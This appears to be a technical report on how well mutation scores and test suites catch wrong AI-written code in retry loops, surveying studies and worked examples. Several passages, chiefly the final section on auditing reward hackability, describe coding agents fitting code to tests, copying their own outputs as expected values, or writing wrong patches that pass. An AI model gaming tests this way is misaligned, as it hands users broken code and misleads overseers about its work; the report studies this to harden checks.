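AI models write code that looks competent but often needs more than one small change to be correct. *GameEngineBench* (2026) tested eleven configurations of coding agents on 110 tasks in video game projects. Only 24 of the 1,210 submissions failed to compile. Of the 821 that built and ran but failed a test, 74.9% failed at least one test of a property that no single function controls, such as the order of events or agreement between a server and a player's machine. Changing the code in one place will often not be enough to fix such a fault.

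Omissions break the assumption too, because mutation operators that swap symbols or delete statements cannot add the branch missing from the wrong median function. Code an agent has fitted to the tests is even further from correct, since no single change turns a table of five answers into a function that computes medians.

#### Do tests for simple faults catch a model's complex ones?

In *GameEngineBench*, 493 submissions passed all the shallower tests, but 209 of them failed a full-session test, which runs the game from start to finish. This shows that a suite that checks functions one by one can accept many programs whose parts do not work together. The result does not refute the coupling effect, because the shallower tests also missed about a third of the simple mutants.

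The coupling effect is the claim that tests that catch simple faults also catch many complex ones. Even where this mostly holds, retries make it harder to rely on, because a loop that keeps submitting new candidates will sooner or later submit one with a complex fault that the tests miss. Experiments that compare mutants with real faults can measure how often real faults escape tests that kill mutants.

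### Survivors that don't matter, and kills that count twice

Some mutants behave exactly like the original program. If a function returns the larger of two numbers by testing whether a > b, changing `>` to `>=` makes no difference, because when the numbers are equal either one is the right answer. No test can kill such an equivalent mutant, so the formula for the mutation score leaves these out:

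mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Zhu and colleagues cite experiments in which an average of 8.8% of mutants were equivalent. No algorithm can identify them all. Budd and colleagues show that a method that could always generate tests to kill every non-equivalent mutant could also decide whether two programs are equivalent, by running both on those tests and comparing the results. That problem is undecidable for most programming languages.

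People therefore have to judge the surviving mutants, and they make mistakes. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, examined 30 mutants that had survived the tests of an air traffic control simulator and at first judged six of them impossible to kill. Four of the six differed from the original only at exact values that seemed unlikely to occur. Canedo then killed all four by writing a test for each.

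A surviving mutant may also differ from the original program in a way that the specification allows. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) mutated programs that had passed formal verification and counted a mutant as killed if it failed verification. Of the 492 mutants that compiled, 96 survived, giving a mutation score of 80%. Ten survivors were equivalent to the original, and 32 only made the program reject more inputs, which its specification permitted. Five exposed a real gap in the code that reports the final verdict, and the developers then verified that code too. The score alone does not distinguish these five from the harmless survivors.

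*GameLogicBench* (2026) requires every surviving mutant to lead either to a new assertion or to a written reason why the specification allows the behaviour, a rule that suits any team. The benchmark also keeps a second valid implementation that must always pass. If someone adds a test so specific that this implementation fails, the check has become too strict.

Redundant mutants also distort the score. If order totals are whole numbers, "more than 100" and "at least 101" mean the same thing, so any test that kills one of these mutants in the table also kills the other. The test at 100 therefore closed one gap but raised the score by two mutants. In Canedo's study, one repair to a test killed eight more mutants, but the same three tests killed all eight, so they amounted to a single fault. A test suite can score 95% by killing many easy mutants in one line and still miss one in the line that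 matters most.

The number of mutants grows roughly with the square of a program's length, according to work that Zhu and colleagues cite. With 1,000 mutants and a test suite that takes five minutes, a full run could take more than 80 hours. Tools save time by stopping at the first failing test, by sampling mutants or by leaving out the mutation operators that produce the most mutants. In experiments on ten small programs, leaving out the six most productive operators removed about 60% of the mutants, and tests that killed all the remaining mutants killed 99.71% of the full set. Mutants can also run in parallel if each has its own copy of the code.

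### Expected values that move with the fault

A test oracle is whatever decides whether a result is correct, usually a comparison with an expected value. If a test takes the expected value from the code it checks, a fault can change both sides of the comparison equally. Suppose the shop's program stores 0.9 in a constant called RATE, and a test checks that `price(150)` equals 150 × RATE. If a candidate sets RATE to 0.5, the customer pays half price and the test still passes.

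Canedo found a more serious case in the simulator. Aircraft waiting to land fly an oval whose width depends on their speed, and a test required the width to be within 6% of the expected value. One mutant lowered the speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the oval 24% too narrow. But the test computed the expected width from the program's own formula and the aircraft's actual speed, so the expected width also shrank by 24% and the test did not detect the error.

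More inputs would not have helped. The test checks that the ratio of a measurement m to an expected value e is close to 1. If a fault multiplies both by k, the ratio becomes km/ke, which equals m/e, so the test gives the same verdict with or without the fault, whatever the input.

Canedo then changed the test to compute the expected width from published aviation figures. Together with smaller changes of the same kind, this raised the number of mutants killed from 12 to 21 out of 46 without adding any assertions. In the reverse experiment, on a different part of the simulator, Canedo changed a sound test to read its expected value from the program, and the number killed fell from 18 to 14 out of 19. The evidence comes from one system, whose sole author wrote the code and the tests with the help of a language model. The cancellation itself is arithmetic, though, so it does not depend on who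 wrote the program.

Only some borrowed values do harm. Canedo found six cases in 3 of the simulator's 12 suites of this type, and two of the six accounted for 11 of the 12 mutants that the repairs recovered. In those two, the borrowed value set the standard for the comparison. In the other four, it only placed the aircraft at the start of a scenario, or the test had so much slack that the value hardly mattered.

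Coverage cannot detect the problem, because the faulty code runs and its result reaches an assertion, but mutation testing can, because the mutants survive. But an agent can score well on mutation testing with a wrong test if it gets the expected value by running its own program and copying the output. For the wrong median function, the test would then require the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 to be 3. That test kills mutants of the wrong program and would reject a correct one. Hayhurst and colleagues warn that people who write tests from code tend to treat its outputs as the expected results, which is one reason aviation tests must come from the requirements.

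### What to mutate in a retry loop

Mutation testing requires a program that already passes the tests, and its results are most informative when that program is correct. A retry loop has no passing program until it stops, and that program may still be wrong.

#### A reference solution

Benchmark builders usually avoid the problem by mutating a solution they already trust. In *GameEngineBench*, the full suites killed 97.0% of 567 such mutants, while unit tests alone killed 23.1%. The developers had used the same mutants to find and fix weak tests, so they treat 97.0% as an upper bound on the detection rate for new faults.

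Who chooses the faults also matters. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) describes a suite that had passed code believed correct and failed code believed broken. An outside reader who knew the names of the checks but not the test data then specified ten new faults, and the suite caught five. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) chooses faults more systematically by having coding agents create mutants for each section of a specification. It drops any mutant that fails more than 20% of the unrelated tests, because almost any suite would catch such a fault.

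Most teams that run a retry loop have no reference solution, because with one they would not need the loop. Some teams do have one, for example those translating a program into another language or making it faster, who can use the old version as the reference. In a mature code base, a team can also mutate the existing code to see how well the tests protect behaviour that the AI should leave alone.

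#### The accepted candidate

A team can instead mutate the model's code after the loop accepts it. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, runs a mutation tool on only the files that the model changed, and samples mutants if the suite is slow. Surviving mutants show which behaviour the check does not constrain, and the auditor probes those places first. This approach needs no reference solution and directs a reviewer to particular lines.

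However, a high score is only weak evidence that the candidate is correct. The table of five answers would get a perfect score, because changing any entry makes a test fail. A team that required a minimum mutation score would accept this program and might reject one that actually computes the answers but has a few lines the tests don't check.

Using the candidate to improve the suite can also remove tests that would expose the candidate's errors. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) discards any generated test that fails on the original, unmutated code, on the grounds that such a test has the wrong expected value. This rule is sensible when the original code is correct, but with the incorrect median function it would discard the one test that exposes the error, which expects 2.5 for the input 1, 2, 3, 4. When a new test fails on an accepted candidate, somebody should compare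 the test with the specification before deleting it.

#### Whole wrong solutions

Mutants can also be complete programs based on a misunderstanding of the task. *LoLBench* (2026) alters one section of the written proposal for a software change, then has a language model rewrite the reference solution to match the altered text. The rewritten solution must still pass the tests of existing behaviour, and model judges and experts confirm that it really differs from the reference. The benchmark's original tests for the new behaviour killed 61% of 1,688 such solutions, and an expanded set killed 96%.

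*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) targets gaps in the check more directly. It gives a model the task, a correct solution and the short original tests from HumanEval or MBPP, and asks for an incorrect program that passes those tests but fails the much larger extended suite.

These programs resemble a generator's mistakes more closely than a swapped symbol does, because they can leave out a requirement or apply the wrong rule throughout. Both methods start from a correct solution and need something stronger than the check to confirm that a variant is wrong. A team without a correct solution could instead alter the specification and have a model implement the altered version from scratch. For example, if the altered specification gives the discount only to orders over 100, a person can confirm the difference with one order of exactly 100. If the test suite accepts that program, the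 team has found a gap in the suite before the retry loop runs.

Even so, these programs only approximate the generator's own mistakes, because a model told to break each requirement in turn spreads its errors more evenly across the requirements than a model trying to meet them all.

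## Whether mutation scores predict the detection of real faults

A mutation score measures how well tests catch artificial faults, but teams need their tests to catch real ones. To find out whether the score predicts this, researchers collect bugs that developers have already fixed, build many test suites for the same programs, and check whether the suites that kill more mutants also catch more of the bugs. They usually report a correlation coefficient (r), which is 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together in a straight line.

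### Real faults and the mutants that resemble them

For *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues collected 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs totalling 321,000 lines of code. For each fault they had the faulty version, the fixed version, and at least one test that fails on the faulty version and passes on the fixed one. They also made about 230,000 mutants of the fixed versions.

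The first comparison used the developers' own test suites, with and without the test that exposes each fault. If adding that test also kills a mutant that had survived until then, the fault is "coupled" to the mutant, and a tester trying to kill the mutant might have caught the fault too. Of the faults, 73% were coupled to at least one mutant.

Coverage explains part of that result, because a test that reaches new code usually kills some mutants there. Of the 480 tests that exposed a fault, 222 executed statements that no other test had reached, and these killed an average of 28 additional mutants each. The other 258 killed an average of two additional mutants, and 40% of them killed none. Catching a real fault in code the suite already executes therefore barely raises the mutation score. In a program with 1,000 mutants, two more kills raise it by 0.2 percentage points.

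No mutants matched the remaining 95 faults. Better mutation operators could have matched 32 of them, for example by swapping two arguments in a function call. For the other 63, about 17% of all the faults, Just and colleagues found no obvious operator that would help. In 37 of those 63, the algorithm was wrong and the developers had to modify or rewrite it. A language model that misunderstands a task is likely to make this kind of error.

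To measure the correlation between mutation score and fault detection, the study needed many test suites for each fault, so it used three tools to generate 35,141 of them. For 194 faults, some generated suites caught the fault and others missed it. For 182 of those faults, the suites that caught the fault had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the comparison included only mutants in code that both suites executed. A suite that caught a fault has a higher score than one that missed it 66% to 81% of the time, depending on the program, compared with 50% by chance. The correlations were mostly moderate or strong, and in four of the five programs they were stronger than those for statement coverage.

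### Comparing suites of the same size

Just and colleagues did not control for the number of tests. Adding tests to a suite tends to increase both the number of mutants it kills and the number of faults it catches, so the two can be correlated even if killing mutants has little to do with catching faults.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, had raised this problem for coverage. Its correlation with effectiveness was moderate to high when they ignored suite size, but mostly low to moderate when they compared suites of equal size. According to a summary of the paper for programmers by It Will Never Work in Theory (2021), the number of tests has most of the predictive value. But Inozemtseva and Holmes measured effectiveness by mutants killed, so their result concerns whether coverage predicts mutation scores, not whether either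 one predicts the detection of real faults.

At the same conference, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce presented *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014). They point out that practitioners seldom compare several suites for one program, because they have only one and want to know how good it is. Using suites from a large set of open-source projects, they found that statement coverage predicted mutant kills better than the more demanding kinds of coverage did. Adding suite size to their model did not improve its predictions.

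Papadakis, Shin and colleagues applied the control for suite size to real faults in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018). They used 231 faults from the same five Java programs and 68 from four C programs. For each fault, they drew 10,000 random suites from a pool of developer-written and generated tests. When the suites varied in size, most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of equal size, the correlations fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

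One reason is that most mutants are unrelated to any particular fault. For half the faults, at least one mutant behaved almost exactly like the fault, with a similarity of 0.9 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. But only about 1% of all mutants had a similarity above 0.5. The mutation score weights every mutant equally, so the few informative ones barely affect it.

High mutation scores still helped suites detect faults. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top-scoring 10% of suites at each size with all suites of that size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the top suites' chance of catching the fault was higher by an average of 11 percentage points for the Java faults and 46 for the C faults. There was no significant improvement for 40% of the Java faults and 13% of the C faults.

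Fault detection can improve greatly even when its correlation with mutation score is weak. Suppose the top tenth of suites by mutation score catch a fault 70% of the time and the rest catch it 30% of the time. The correlation between being in the top tenth and catching the fault is only 0.25, because most of the suites that catch it are outside the top tenth.

### Whether size is the right thing to control

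In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), Chen, Gopinath and colleagues argue that test suite size is not a confounding variable, meaning an outside factor that distorts the relationship between mutation score and fault detection.

For the shop's discount function, tests at 50 and 150 killed five of the eight mutants, and adding tests at 100 and 99 killed the rest. The tester doubled the size of the suite to raise its mutation score. Comparing it only with other four-test suites shows whether these four tests are better than, say, tests at 10, 20, 30 and 40, but not how much the suite gained from the two new tests.

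Both comparisons are useful. A team deciding between 50 tests that target mutants and 50 other tests should compare suites of equal size. A team that wants to know whether its suite catches more faults than it did last month should compare the two versions without adjusting for size, because adjusting would remove part of the improvement it wants to measure.

Chen and colleagues propose treating suite size as a covariate, recording it and adjusting for it in the analysis instead of forcing every suite to the same size. They also propose "probabilistic coupling", a way to estimate how well a set of mutants represents a given fault. They use it to approximate the probability that a suite killing all the mutants would catch the fault. This probability is more useful for a retry loop than a correlation, which shows only whether better scores tend to go with better detection, not how many faults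 get through.

### Tests written by language models

Much of this evidence comes from suites that researchers built by sampling tests from a large pool. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the analysis with tests written by language models. They asked 11 models to write tests for the buggy and fixed versions of 318 Java methods with known bugs, drawn from 17 projects. They ran two of the models both with and without reasoning, so there were 13 settings, which produced 8,268 suites containing 101,123 tests. A suite caught a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one.

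They first averaged the results for each setting, then checked whether the tests also caught more bugs in settings with higher scores. The table gives the correlations for tests written from the fixed code, for full suites and suites cut to ten randomly chosen tests.

| Measure | Full suites | Ten tests per suite |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation score, all mutants | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Mutation score, only mutants the tests executed | 0.49 | 0.53 |
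| Branch coverage | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Statement coverage | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Modified condition coverage | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The two correlations for the mutation score that leaves out unexecuted mutants are not statistically significant. This score ignores code the tests never reach, so a suite can score well by testing a small part of a method thoroughly.

The figure of 0.86 rests on only 13 data points, and a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.96. That interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats the settings as independent, although some are the same model with reasoning on and off. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

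Zhao, Zhou and Cohen then looked at each model separately. They drew 1,000 random sets of 100 methods, with the tests the model had written for them, and checked whether the sets with higher scores caught more bugs. The correlation between mutation score and bug detection was weak (below 0.4) for every model. The correlations for coverage were typically below 0.2.

A likely explanation is that some models are consistently better at writing tests, and averages over hundreds of methods show this difference. A single model's scores vary mainly because the methods vary. A simple method may have mutants that are easy to kill and still contain a bug that appears only for an unusual input.

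Mutation scores averaged over many methods can therefore help someone choose a model to write tests, although branch coverage did just as well in this study and takes far less computation. A mutation score is much less useful for judging a single suite, because a score of 90% instead of 80% is only a weak sign that the suite will catch the next bug.

Suite size mattered little here. The correlation between the number of tests and the mutation score was about 0.03 in the pooled data, and cutting every suite to the same size lowered the other correlations only slightly. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen suggest that a model writes more tests when a method needs more, whereas a suite drawn from a shared pool improves automatically as it grows.

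### Tests written from buggy code

The correlations in the table come from tests that the models wrote after reading correct code. When the models read the buggy version instead, coverage correlated only weakly with catching the bug, whether the researchers pooled the models, compared them or looked at each one separately.

In one example, a method that compares two pieces of text should treat "abc" as equal to "abc" even if the program stores one of them as a different type of object, but the buggy version returned false. The same model wrote a test requiring true after reading the correct version and a test requiring false after reading the buggy one. Both tests trigger the bug, but the test written from the buggy code would fail on the corrected code.

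Mutation testing does not apply when the original code contains the bug, because it needs a test suite that passes on that code, and any test that exposes the bug will fail.

An agent that writes a function and then tests for it is in this position whenever the function is wrong. If it instead writes tests for trusted code before changing that code, the more favourable results apply, but only to behaviour that the change should preserve.

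### Does killing more mutants catch more faults?

Even if the score predicts little by itself, testers might still use the surviving mutants to decide where to add tests. The evidence that models can write tests that kill these mutants is much stronger than the evidence that those tests catch more real faults.

*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* reports a pre-registered experiment, in which the researcher published the design and analysis plan before collecting data. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote five starting test suites for each of four Python modules. The same model, acting as a critic, then received the list of surviving mutants and wrote tests to kill them, for up to four rounds. On average, the new tests killed 78% of the survivors (95% interval: 59% to 94%). Module averages ranged from 50% to 99%.

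When GPT-5.6 Terra acted as the critic, the kill rate was 18 percentage points higher. However, 39 of the 66 extra kills came from one run in which Claude first broke the required format and then hit the limit on output length. In an earlier experiment, the same limit had falsely given the OpenAI model an overwhelming advantage. Almost all of that advantage disappeared once the researcher discovered that the limit had been silently cutting off Claude's replies.

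The experiment did not use real faults, so the 78% measures only an effect on mutants. The critic also saw the mutants it was later scored on, so it could improve the score without improving the suite's ability to catch anything else. A team can test for this by showing the critic a random half of the surviving mutants and scoring the new tests on the other half, although near-duplicate mutants will make the result look somewhat better than it should.

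Meta's ACH (Automated Compliance Hardening), a 2025 system, runs a similar process at industrial scale. One agent generates a few mutants with faults related to a particular concern, another looks for mutants that are equivalent to the original program, and a third writes tests to kill the rest. Al-Ahmad and colleagues report that it ran on 10,795 classes in Kotlin, a language used for Android apps. This shows that the method is practical for a large company, but not how many real faults the new tests catch. Choosing a few relevant mutants does make sense, because Papadakis and colleagues found that only about 1% of ordinary mutants behave much like a given fault.

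Some evidence does involve real faults. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Fraser, Just and colleagues, 2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants and found that developers who use mutation testing write more tests and leave fewer mutants alive over time. It also examined high-priority faults that developers had fixed. Mutation testing on the changes that introduced those faults would have reported a surviving mutant that could have led someone to prevent the fault. But someone would still have had to write a test for the mutant, and a test can kill the mutant but miss the fault.

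The data from Just and colleagues suggest a smaller benefit than the 78% reduction in surviving mutants. EvoSuite, one of their test generators, can aim either to cover branches or to kill mutants. When it aimed to cover branches, 21.1% of its suites caught the real fault, compared with 24.1% when it aimed to kill mutants, even though the mutant-killing suites had about eight times as many tests on average. Just and colleagues did not design this as a test of hardening, and EvoSuite is much older than current language models.

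A better experiment would be to harden a test suite against mutants, then run the original and hardened suites on wrong candidates that the generator actually produced. The change in the false acceptance rate would show how much the hardening helps a retry loop.

### Why a 95% score does not mean a 5% false acceptance rate

A suite that kills 95% of mutants does not necessarily have a false acceptance rate (f) of 5%, so the risk of a retry loop can't be calculated from the mutation score alone. The score depends only on the original program, the mutation operators and the tests, while f also depends on which wrong programs the generator writes.

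In Iyengar's reanalysis of HumanEval, f was about 20 times as high for GPT-4o as for Vicuna-7B, although the tests, and therefore their mutation score, were the same.

The difference is one of weighting. Suppose we sort wrong programs into kinds, and the suite misses a fraction mᵢ of the programs of kind i. Let uᵢ be the share of mutants that are of that kind, and gᵢ the share of the generator's wrong candidates. Then:

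1 − mutation score = Σ uᵢmᵢ

f = Σ gᵢmᵢ

A test suite's mutation score equals the share of the model's real faults it detects if the model makes each kind of error as often as the mutation tool does, or if the suite misses every kind equally often. Neither condition is likely to hold. A mutation tool spreads small edits over all the code, while a capable model usually gets ordinary cases right and makes most of its mistakes on unusual ones.

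Suppose a program has 1,000 mutants, and two test suites each kill 950 of them. Four fifths of the mutants affect ordinary inputs, but four fifths of the generator's wrong candidates fail on unusual inputs.

| Where the error shows | Mutants | Share of wrong candidates | Missed by suite A | Missed by suite B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | 800 | 20% | 48 (6%) | 0 (0%) |
| Unusual inputs | 200 | 80% | 2 (1%) | 50 (25%) |
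| All mutants | 1,000 | | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |

If each suite misses wrong candidates of each kind as often as it misses mutants of that kind, f is 2% for suite A (20% of 6% plus 80% of 1%) and 20% for suite B (80% of 25%). Both suites have a mutation score of 95%, but suite B would accept wrong candidates ten times as often.

Retries make the difference matter more. On a task that the generator cannot solve, a loop with ten attempts accepts a wrong output 18% of the time with suite A and 89% of the time with suite B. The loop accepts only candidates that pass, so every error it accepts is of a kind that the suite misses. With suite B, all the accepted errors involve unusual inputs, where a person trying out the program is also least likely to notice them.

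The example relies on the generous assumption that mutants can stand in for the generator's mistakes if they are of the same general kind. Faults such as the 37 wrong algorithms that Just and colleagues found may have no matching mutants, in which case the mutation score doesn't indicate how often the suite misses them.

Feedback and training can also raise the false acceptance rate without changing the mutation score, because they alter the candidates but not the tests or the mutants.

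### What a low score proves

A surviving mutant that violates the specification is a wrong program that the suite accepts. Establishing this requires no estimates or assumptions about the generator. If many such mutants survive, the suite leaves a lot of behaviour unchecked, and the mutants show exactly where. In the shop's program, the mutant that changes `>=` to `>` survives the original two tests, so those tests would accept code that charges full price for an order of exactly 100.

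A low score does not prove that f is high, because the generator may never make the mistakes that the surviving mutants represent. Nor does it prove that the tests fail at their purpose. Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests*, studied tests from three Python projects, one written by Claude and two mainly by people. Leith undid the code change that had accompanied each of 998 tests and ran the test again. Between 95% and 98% of the tests failed, as they should. Leith then mutated the lines that those changes had touched, and tests from the same changes killed only 45% to 53% of the mutants. The high detection rate is not surprising, because each test was written for the change that Leith undid. But the gap between the two rates shows why Leith concludes that the kill rate has "no validated absolute scale".

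If f is low even though the score is low, the loop depends on the generator's habits rather than on the check. A new model, a different prompt or a few rounds of error messages can change those habits without the tests detecting it. Before using a low-scoring suite in a retry loop, a team should read through the surviving mutants and decide which would do harm if the generator produced them. The score counts a mutant that deletes a permission check the same as one that misspells a log message, so it can't show which survivors are harmful.

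## Measuring how often wrong outputs pass

A team can measure the false acceptance rate (f) by collecting wrong candidates from its own generator and calculating the fraction that pass the check. Unlike a mutation score, this fraction reflects the mistakes the generator makes.

The team chooses tasks like those the loop will run on and samples candidates with the same model, prompt, tools and settings. If the loop returns error messages, the sample needs to include attempts that follow them. The team then decides which candidates are wrong, using a method more reliable than the check, such as a much larger held-out test suite, a trusted program that does the same job, or expert review. Rejected candidates need labels too, because some are correct, but labeling a random sample of them is usually enough.

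Suppose a team samples 50 candidates for each of 40 tasks and finds that 600 of the 2,000 are wrong. The check accepted 12 of the 600, so the pooled f is 2%. But all 12 came from two tasks with 15 wrong candidates each, so f is 40% on those two tasks, and the check accepted no wrong candidates on the other 38. On a task the generator cannot solve, a loop with ten attempts accepts a wrong output 18% of the time if f is 2% and 99% of the time if f is 40%. The team should report the rate for each task as well as the pooled rate.

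### An early measurement

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a DeepMind system that wrote huge numbers of programs for each contest problem and filtered them with tests. To see how reliable such tests were, the researchers used a small version of the model and, in each of several datasets, manually checked one program that passed the tests for each of 50 problems. They found that 60% of these programs were wrong in APPS, 30% in HumanEval and 62% in the first version of CodeContests.

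These figures, which the paper calls false positive rates, are accepted error shares, because the researchers looked only at programs that had passed. The model tried each CodeContests problem up to a million times. When few of those attempts are correct, most of the passing programs can be wrong even if f is small.

The researchers then made new test inputs by altering existing ones, keeping an input only if 30 correct solutions gave the same output for it. This raised the average number of tests per problem from 12 to 204. They also dropped problems with too few tests. In CodeContests, the share of passing programs that were wrong fell from 62% to 4%. The 4% is two programs out of 50, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 14%. Counting programs that are too slow as wrong raises the share to 46%.

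### How many wrong candidates a team needs

A check that accepts none of the wrong candidates in a sample may still have an f above zero. If the true rate is f, the check rejects n independent wrong candidates in a row with probability (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of f that makes this probability 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n

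Showing that f is below 0.5% therefore takes about 600 wrong candidates with no false acceptances, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. One false acceptance raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. To support the same 0.5% claim, a team would need about 950 wrong candidates if it finds one false acceptance and about 1,260 if it finds two.

The measurement takes more attempts when the generator is good. A model that succeeds on 90% of its attempts has to make about 6,000 of them to produce 600 wrong candidates. If the team repairs the tests after finding a false acceptance, it also needs new candidates, because the repaired tests may reject all of the old ones and still have other gaps.

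The bound assumes independent candidates, but wrong candidates for the same task tend to pass or fail together. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that a suite with a gap accepts the same wrong program every time it appears. Suppose 5% of a team's test suites accept every wrong candidate and the rest accept none, so that f averages 5%. A team that collects 100 wrong candidates from each of six tasks has a 74% chance of seeing no false acceptances, and would then wrongly conclude that f is below 0.5%. If the team instead collected one wrong candidate from each of 600 tasks, it would almost certainly see false acceptances, so the number of tasks matters more than the number of candidates when estimating f for tasks in general.

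### When the labels are wrong

Several studies label solutions to MBPP tasks using MBPP+, which has about 105 tests per task compared with MBPP's three. Zhang trained a small Qwen model on MBPP and examined all 2,821 cases in which a program passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Only 47.6% of these programs had a confirmed bug (95% interval: 36% to 61%). The shares for two other small models were 45% and 63%.

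This can change an estimate a lot. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect checks in model training, reports that the original MBPP tests accept 15.3% of the programs that the extended tests reject. If fewer than half of those accepted programs are really wrong, f is about 8%. Stroebl and colleagues and Iyengar also used MBPP+ labels, so their error rates for MBPP may be too high.

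Labelling a few correct candidates as wrong inflates the measured f most when the generator is good and the true f is low. Suppose a generator makes 10,000 attempts, 90% of them are correct, f is 0.5%, and every correct candidate passes the check. Of the 1,000 wrong candidates, 5 pass. If the labelling method marks 1% of the correct candidates as wrong and makes no other errors, it adds 90 apparent false acceptances. The team would then count 95 false acceptances among 1,090 candidates labelled wrong and report an f of 8.7%, about 17 times the true value.

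Labels can also hide false acceptances if the labelling method has the same gaps as the check. If f is 5% but the larger suite misses half of the wrong candidates that pass the check, the team will measure 2.6%. If neither suite includes a list of even length, the faulty median function will count as correct.

Developers' tests are not always good enough to serve as labels. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set built from real repositories, and judged that the tests for 1,091 of them reject a reasonable fix. Teams without a trusted solution sometimes have a model write several programs and use the majority output as the expected one. *X-Coder* (2026) tried this with eight programs on tasks with known answers, and the majority was wrong 5.27% of the time. If such errors were independent, 66% of suites with 20 tests would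 contain at least one wrong expected output. The real figure is probably lower, because the errors are likely to cluster in hard tasks.

One remedy is to run the labelling suite on programs known to be correct. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) discarded every model-written suite that rejected such a program. The remaining suites rejected at most 5% of correct programs, compared with 58% to 92% before filtering. But in one set, 43% of the remaining suites were vacuous, so the team should also confirm that each suite rejects some programs known to be wrong.

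Grading errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so an unchanged pass rate does not show that the labels are sound. *CodeAssay* (2026) regraded 1,890 programs after auditing its tests and task descriptions. The regrading changed 9% of the labels, 83 from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, so the overall pass rate hardly moved.

### What a small pilot can forecast

Iyengar uses a small pilot sample to forecast how a system will perform with many more attempts. The pilot usually has 8 to 64 candidates per task, each with a correctness label and the check's verdict. From these, Iyengar estimates how the solve rate and f vary across tasks, then averages the success formula over that variation. The table compares the errors of these forecasts, in percentage points, with those of a power law, a simple curve that extends the trend in the pilot.

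| Forecast | Largest number of attempts | Error, Iyengar's method | Error, power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on CodeContests, checked by public tests | 8,192 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Success on HumanEval, checked by the original tests | about 128 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Success on SWE-bench Verified, where a model judge's score must reach a pass mark | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Success on SWE-bench Verified, where the candidate with the highest score wins | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
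| Chance that any attempt is correct, on MATH and CodeContests | 8,192 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The method does better than the power law when the check only accepts or rejects, because false acceptances then limit the success rate and the power law doesn't account for that limit. It does worse when the highest-scoring attempt is chosen, because the result then depends on a few extreme scores that a small pilot rarely contains. It also does slightly worse at forecasting whether any attempt will be correct, a forecast that doesn't involve the check.

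Forecasts can be inaccurate when they pool error rates, applying the same judge error rates to every question. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, taking a majority vote of nine judge calls instead of using one raised success by 4.8 points with 64 candidates. A forecast with pooled rates predicted a gain of 10.0 points, while one with separate rates for each question predicted 4.6.

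The pilot must also come from the generator that the team will deploy. When Iyengar used a small pilot of the oldest agents submitted to SWE-bench Verified, every method badly underestimated how many tasks later agents would solve. The rate at which the check passes wrong answers, f, can also change with the generator. Gupta and Joshi cite a model judge that passed 32% of a weak generator's wrong answers but 83% of a stronger one's.

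An estimate with an error of two percentage points is accurate enough for choosing how many attempts to make, but not for showing that a loop accepts a wrong output less than once in 1,000 runs. A pilot also cannot show that f is low for an individual task. If all 32 candidates for a task are wrong and the check rejects every one, the upper bound on f for that task is still 9%. The bound is 31% with 8 candidates and 4.6% with 64.

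A pilot is better at finding the tasks where wrong programs pass most often. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and recorded how often a program passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Tasks ranked in nearly the same order by this measure as by false acceptances during training, with a correlation of 0.80. False acceptances did not increase over 400 training steps, which suggests that the models kept making the same mistakes instead of learning to exploit the tests. The models were small and the training runs short, so the result may not hold for larger models or longer runs.

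### Searching for a wrong output that passes

Random sampling may miss wrong outputs that the generator rarely writes today but could learn to write. To look for them, a team can have a model try to write wrong outputs that pass the checks.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for wrong patches that pass the tests in 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, Rajan gave a model the issue, the tests that a fix must pass and the beginning of the developers' fix, and asked for up to three patches that would pass without solving the issue. Rajan ran the patches and compared each one that passed with the developers' fix on 6 to 12 inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the fix in 22.4% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 57.8%, averaged over three runs.

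Comparing the patches with the developers' fix was essential because, when Sonnet 5.5 could not see any of that fix, 31% of the passing patches it offered as wrong were identical to it apart from formatting. A patch that behaves differently from the fix is not always wrong either. In the main runs, the difference appeared on an input described in the issue for only 21.8% of the tasks.

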